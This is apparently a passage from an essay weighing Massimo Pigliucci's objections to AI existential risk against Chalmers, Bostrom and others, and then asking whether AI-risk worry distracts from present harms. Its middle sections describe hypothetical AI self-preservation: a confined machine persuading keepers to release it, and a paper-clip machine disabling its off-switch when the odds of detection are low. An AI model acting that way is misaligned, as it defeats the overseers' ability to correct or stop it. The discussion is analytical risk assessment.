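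Pigliucci's other doubt was whether a brain can be described as an algorithm. He defined an algorithm as a method for solving a particular problem in a finite number of steps, and asked whether the problem a brain solves is supposed to be survival, what to have for dinner, or which movie to see. He had a point, since calling everything an algorithm explains nothing. But Chalmers noted that AI needn't be a conventional program. If the brain relies on some other physical process, engineers could try to build a machine that uses it too.

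Today's language models run on ordinary computers, but nobody wrote rules for what they should say. They acquired their abilities by training on enormous numbers of examples. So Pigliucci's claim that human intelligence may not be algorithmic "in the same sense in which computer programs are" could be true without limiting what AI can do.

Consciousness would matter to the risk case if general intelligence required it and computers couldn't have it, because then computers couldn't have general intelligence. Pigliucci doesn't seem to have made this argument, though his remark that intelligence and consciousness occur together in humans suggests the first premise. But their occurring together is poor evidence that one requires the other. Every creature known to do algebra also digests food, yet algebra doesn't require digestion. The argument also gets weaker as computers improve, because whenever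 one does something that was supposed to require consciousness, either the task didn't require it or the computer is conscious.

People already judge what AI systems do without settling what the systems feel, and they can treat goals the same way. A chess program doesn't long to win the way Kasparov did, but it will still take an undefended queen. Chalmers admitted that describing future machines as having values might be a kind of anthropomorphism. He used "values" broadly, for anything that plays the part of a goal or preference. His counterpart to the paper-clip machine values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence, and he argued that people could not expect to survive it in the long run.

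Chalmers considered two reasons for hope. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral, so a superintelligence might be good because of its intelligence. Chalmers leaned toward David Hume's opposing view that a fully rational being can have any values. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that whether machines obey the law matters more than whether they share human values. Chalmers doubted that a far more powerful machine would have much incentive to obey human laws, and worried that the machine's own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

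Pigliucci's own view of morality makes the Kantian hope harder to hold. In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, a reply to Yudkowsky and another writer, Pigliucci (2013) called the Singularity and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience". But he also held that only the biology of social animals makes life better than paper clips, and that neither logic nor physics does. A computer has no such biology, so on his account it wouldn't come to care about people just by reasoning well. Its designers would have to give it that concern some other way. He was writing about the foundations of ethics and didn't draw this conclusion, but it is close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe.

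### Pulling the plug

Pigliucci's remark about unplugging the machines was a reply to a proposal Chalmers made in the 2009 talk. Chalmers suggested developing AI inside a virtual world, where people could study it before it had any access to the real world, and keeping it from "leaking" out. Pigliucci asked how a virtual intelligence could possibly leak. He wondered whether it would be like a Star Trek hologram gone nuts, and said the easiest course would be to unplug the computers running the virtual world.

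The published paper explains the leak. A machine that had no effect on people would be useless to them, so somebody has to look at what it does, and that lets out information that can change what people do. Chalmers imagined a machine telling its keepers about the diseases it could cure and the lives it could save in the coming days if they gave it more access. Yudkowsky had already run experiments in which a person played the confined machine and tried to talk another person into releasing it. These experiments can't show how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but they do show that the keeper is the weak point.

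Chalmers concluded that people could not confine a superintelligence that wanted to get out. He was more hopeful about confining earlier, weaker systems, if people didn't communicate with them and kept information about human beings away from them. He thought even a collection of human writing would let a superintelligence model much of human psychology. The companies that developed language models met neither condition, since they trained the models on vast amounts of human writing and then invited the public to talk to them.

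Unplugging is a stronger measure than confinement, because a machine without power can't persuade anybody. Chalmers objected on moral grounds that if the machines were conscious, switching off the simulation would be "a form of genocide", and he proposed slowing it down instead. Pigliucci's doubts about machine consciousness help him answer this objection. If a computer can no more be conscious than it can make sugar, nobody has to feel bad about switching one off. This may be the photosynthesis argument's clearest contribution to the question of risk.

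It doesn't answer the practical objection, which comes from Bostrom's point that most goals give a machine a reason to keep running. Suppose his paper-clip machine will make 10 million clips if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it has made any. It will make 8 million clips on average if it leaves the switch alone, and all 10 million if it disables the switch and nobody notices.

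If the operators have a chance *p* of catching the machine, and would then shut it down at once, tampering yields an average of 10 million × (1 − *p*) clips. That is more than 8 million only if *p* is below 20%. In this example, the machine does better by tampering whenever it is less likely to be caught than it was to be switched off anyway. Careful monitoring therefore removes much of the reason to tamper. But a more capable machine would be harder to catch, so the same switch and guards would deter it less.

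The argument has limits. If a machine's whole task is to make a thousand clips by noon, turning it off at one o'clock doesn't interfere with that task. Designers can also try to train a system to accept shutdown, whatever else it is doing. Even a system with a reason to resist may be unable to do so. Cutting the power will stop a program that has no information about the switch or can't affect anything outside one well-guarded computer.

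Pigliucci's suggestion of unplugging the machine was sensible for the case he was discussing, an experiment running on machines that its creators control. It works less well for a system that has copied itself to computers elsewhere, because its owners may not know where all the copies are. It also works less well for a system that a hospital depends on every day. Shutting that system down would hurt patients, so its owners would first want to be very sure that something was wrong, and a system with a reason to stay on would also have a reason to keep them unsure.

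## Does concern about superintelligence draw attention from present problems?

Someone could accept that a dangerous AI is possible and hard to unplug, and still think that poverty or climate change deserves the money more. Pigliucci comes closest to this view in *Some thoughts on Effective Altruism*, an essay that hardly mentions AI. Among the movement's groups, he lists GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and "nuts and semi-nuts" such as the Singularity Institute (MIRI's old name) and the discussion forum LessWrong. Among its prominent people, he lists the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill, "questionable thinkers like Nick Bostrom", and "despicable billionaires like Elon Musk". He gives no reasons for his verdicts on Bostrom, the Singularity Institute or LessWrong.

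On longtermism, Pigliucci argues that because resources are finite, whatever people devote to animals or to humans who don't exist yet is "subtracted from the quest for wellbeing of currently living humans". He asks, but doesn't answer, whether anyone has duties to future members of the species, how far into the future those duties would reach, and how to balance them against urgent needs today.

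Pigliucci doesn't seem to have said anywhere that worry about AI takes attention from present problems. When a commenter on his 2011 post brought up extinction by unfriendly machines, he replied about simulation and uploading. His complaint about Chalmers's 2009 talk was that it gave philosophy a bad name. The roboticist Alan Winfield did make the charge in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), writing that needless worry about the Singularity distracts people from climate change and bioterrorism.

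Pigliucci's point that money spent on one thing can't be spent on another is true of all spending. A city that pays for an orchestra can't use the same money to feed the hungry, but Pigliucci would still want it to fund the orchestra. He objects to utilitarianism partly because it would leave nothing for art, music or sport while anyone was miserable, so he can't think that the most urgent need always comes first. Budgets are finite, so we have to choose what to fund, but that alone doesn't show which choice is right.

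Effective altruists ask people to compare the good they would do in their planned career with the good they would do by earning as much as possible and giving the money away. Pigliucci objects that such counterfactual reasoning is "next to impossible" to test. He also cites the critic Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry, who warns that reliable numbers are hard to find for complex problems and long-term scenarios. Gobry's warning applies to AI risk because there are no past superintelligences to estimate the odds from.

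But the same essay describes trials in Kenya in which deworming medicine improved children's test scores and new textbooks didn't. Pigliucci uses them to show that a result may not carry over to New York or last for long. The trials also show that people can test some counterfactuals, because the children who didn't get the medicine show roughly what would have happened without it. Nobody can run such a trial on a whole career or on human extinction, but two political scientists have run one to test the claim that AI risk is a distraction from present problems.

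### Duties that begin nearby

Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's wellbeing, counting each person's equally. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask how a good person would live. Pigliucci, a Stoic, is a virtue ethicist, and he thinks modern moral philosophy took a wrong turn with Kant and the utilitarians.

Pigliucci and Singer disagree about whether distance matters morally. In Singer's best-known example, you can save a drowning child only by ruining your expensive clothes, and nearly everyone would do it. Singer holds that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, so people should give as readily to save a stranger in Bengal. Pigliucci replies that there is no single moral point of view from which distance is irrelevant. He argues that morality grew out of the instincts that let a social species cooperate, and that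 people can have special duties to neighbors whose happiness depends more directly on them. He doesn't think a child in Bengal matters less in absolute terms. He also expects readers to object that Stoics are supposed to be citizens of the world, and answers by citing Marcus Aurelius, who counted both Rome and the universe as his community.

Pigliucci applies this reasoning only to distance in space, but it extends easily to distance in time. If our duties are stronger where our influence is more direct, then our duties to someone born in the year 3000 are weaker than our duties to the family next door.

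He also objects that utilitarianism leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at a wellbeing of 1 each, would total two trillion. If a bigger total is always better, the second world is better, which strikes most people as absurd. In a note to the essay, Pigliucci accepts the philosopher Richard Chappell's correction that this is a problem for "totalism", a more recent theory in population ethics, and not for utilitarianism as such. A utilitarian who cares only about people who will exist anyway, for example, sees no gain in adding trillions more.

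The correction narrows the objection, since the case for funding deworming medicine doesn't depend on totalism, but it also makes the objection more relevant to existential risk. People who say extinction would be vastly worse than eight billion deaths often count the happy lives that would never begin, and totalism is the simplest reason to count them.

Effective altruism does not depend on utilitarianism. Jeff McMahan points out in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* that Peter Singer's original argument relied on one widely shared intuition and a demand for consistency. Singer, who is a utilitarian, ranks the causes much as Pigliucci might. He told Oxford Political Review that too many resources were going into "rather speculative long-termism", and he has called AI safety nowhere near as immediate as climate change or global poverty. A utilitarian can therefore put present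 problems first by doubting that anyone can do much about remote dangers.

### Is there a fixed supply of worry?

The claim that AI risk is a distraction became popular after ChatGPT, when the editors of *Nature*, among others, asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. It needs three premises:

1. People have a fixed amount of attention and money for threats.
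2. AI risk takes a sizable share of it.
3. Without AI risk, that share would go to present harms.

Even if concern about AI risk draws attention from present harms, that is a problem only if those harms deserve the attention more. This depends partly on whether the risk is real.

The idea that people have a "finite pool of worry" comes from the psychologist Elke Weber, who was writing about climate change. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, apply it to AI. They think superintelligence resembles the Siberian tiger, which people care a great deal about saving, while climate change resembles the sandy blind mole-rat, which people care about much less. They attribute superintelligence's appeal largely to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. They also distinguish worry that rises because of new evidence,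 as when ChatGPT gave people some evidence about what machines might do, from worry that rises for other reasons, as when people watched *Terminator 2*.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that people worry too much about AI. Agar and Vilaça don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can say whether it gets too large a share of worry. A threat that makes a good film can also be real. They mention *Contagion*, a 2011 hit about a pandemic, which came out nine years before Covid. They also allow that 8.1 billion people can divide the worrying among them, so the limit on one person's attention needn't tightly limit how much everyone together can attend to.

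AI risk has taken some official attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, recounts that by late 2023 it had come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street. It is harder to show whether present harms lost attention as a result. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at four ways this might have happened: hype and investment, tech executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion toward the future, and politicians writing laws for future systems. They found little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic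 risk.

One of these researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the group has a stake in the question. Their examples are also few and mostly American. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present systems might prioritize cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, and that might do nothing about a machine that resists shutdown.

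The third premise is the hardest to support. A donor who gives money to AI safety might otherwise have given it to the global poor or a university, or spent it on a yacht. Concern about superintelligence can even bring in money for present problems. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) describes a Cambridge center that, in Undark's view, benefited work on contemporary AI. The center opened with $13 million, secured largely through the efforts of its sister organization, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

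The two kinds of problem also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country flooded with AI-generated disinformation would find it harder to organize against a pandemic. Work on disinformation would then help with both kinds of problem.

The premises seem most plausible where one small budget has to cover everything. If a research council can fund only ten projects, work on superintelligence and work on present harms compete for the same money. The Brookings Institution commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially while researchers have less money. This is close to Pigliucci's argument about finite resources, but it is explicitly about AI.

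### What readers of doomsday headlines thought

The distraction argument is a claim about what people would care about if they heard less about AI doom. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in all between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

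Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential risk, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could cause. After the first experiment, the researchers worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact.

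The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read the headlines.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
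|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only the increase of 0.18 is statistically significant after the researchers correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. The sixth is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, which just misses the usual threshold after correction (*P* = 0.051). This drop matters because it is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right, but it didn't appear in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the change in that experiment between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the earlier one but not a small one.

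In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't stop readers from caring about biased software. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislature has limited time, whereas a survey respondent can give every danger the highest rating. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

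### A danger to people now alive

Neither Bostrom nor any other leading proponent of the risk case seems to have answered Pigliucci's essay. Yudkowsky had debated him years earlier, but about minds rather than priorities. Chappell's correction is a direct reply, but it concerns population ethics, and *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) defends the movement against its critics in general. One reader commented under the essay that arguments over animals, future people and how to measure benefits are "the lifeblood" of effective altruism and don't count against it.

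Proponents have answered this kind of objection, though. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) discusses "priorities objections", which include the claims that superintelligence is too far off and that something else is more important. He replies to the first that superintelligence might come early, and that making it safe might take longer than building it.

The case for worrying about existential risk from AI doesn't need longtermism if the catastrophe might come soon. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80 million deaths, so someone who gave future generations no weight would still have reason to care. The 1% is made up, and Pigliucci would be right to ask where any real figure came from, but that dispute is about evidence rather than duties to the unborn. His own ethics also supports this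 argument, since the catastrophe would kill the neighbors and children to whom he thinks people owe the most.

Leaving out future people does make the stakes much smaller. A project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight of the people now alive, on average. If a hundred trillion people might live later, it would save 100,000 of them as well. Anyone who wants to spend a fortune on a reduction that small still needs longtermism to justify it, and Pigliucci's questions for them are good ones.

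The answer therefore depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it is 150 years away, nearly everyone it threatens is unborn, and Pigliucci's questions apply in full. If it is ten years away, it threatens the same people as malaria and floods do, and donors can compare these risks in the usual way, by size, likelihood and how much their money would help. The speed-up that METR measured in 2026 makes an early date harder to dismiss. But an early date doesn't automatically favor funding AI safety, because research that needs twenty years to produce results would come too late.

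In *The Hinge of History*, Singer proposed a compromise in which people would reduce the risk of extinction by means that also help the living. He suggested that lifting people out of poverty and educating them was about as likely to improve humanity's prospects as almost anything else. The effective altruist who shared the piece doubted that this could reduce the risk of extinction as much as more targeted work. Singer might be right over a century, but if superintelligence is five years away, a child who starts school today will still be in school when it arrives.
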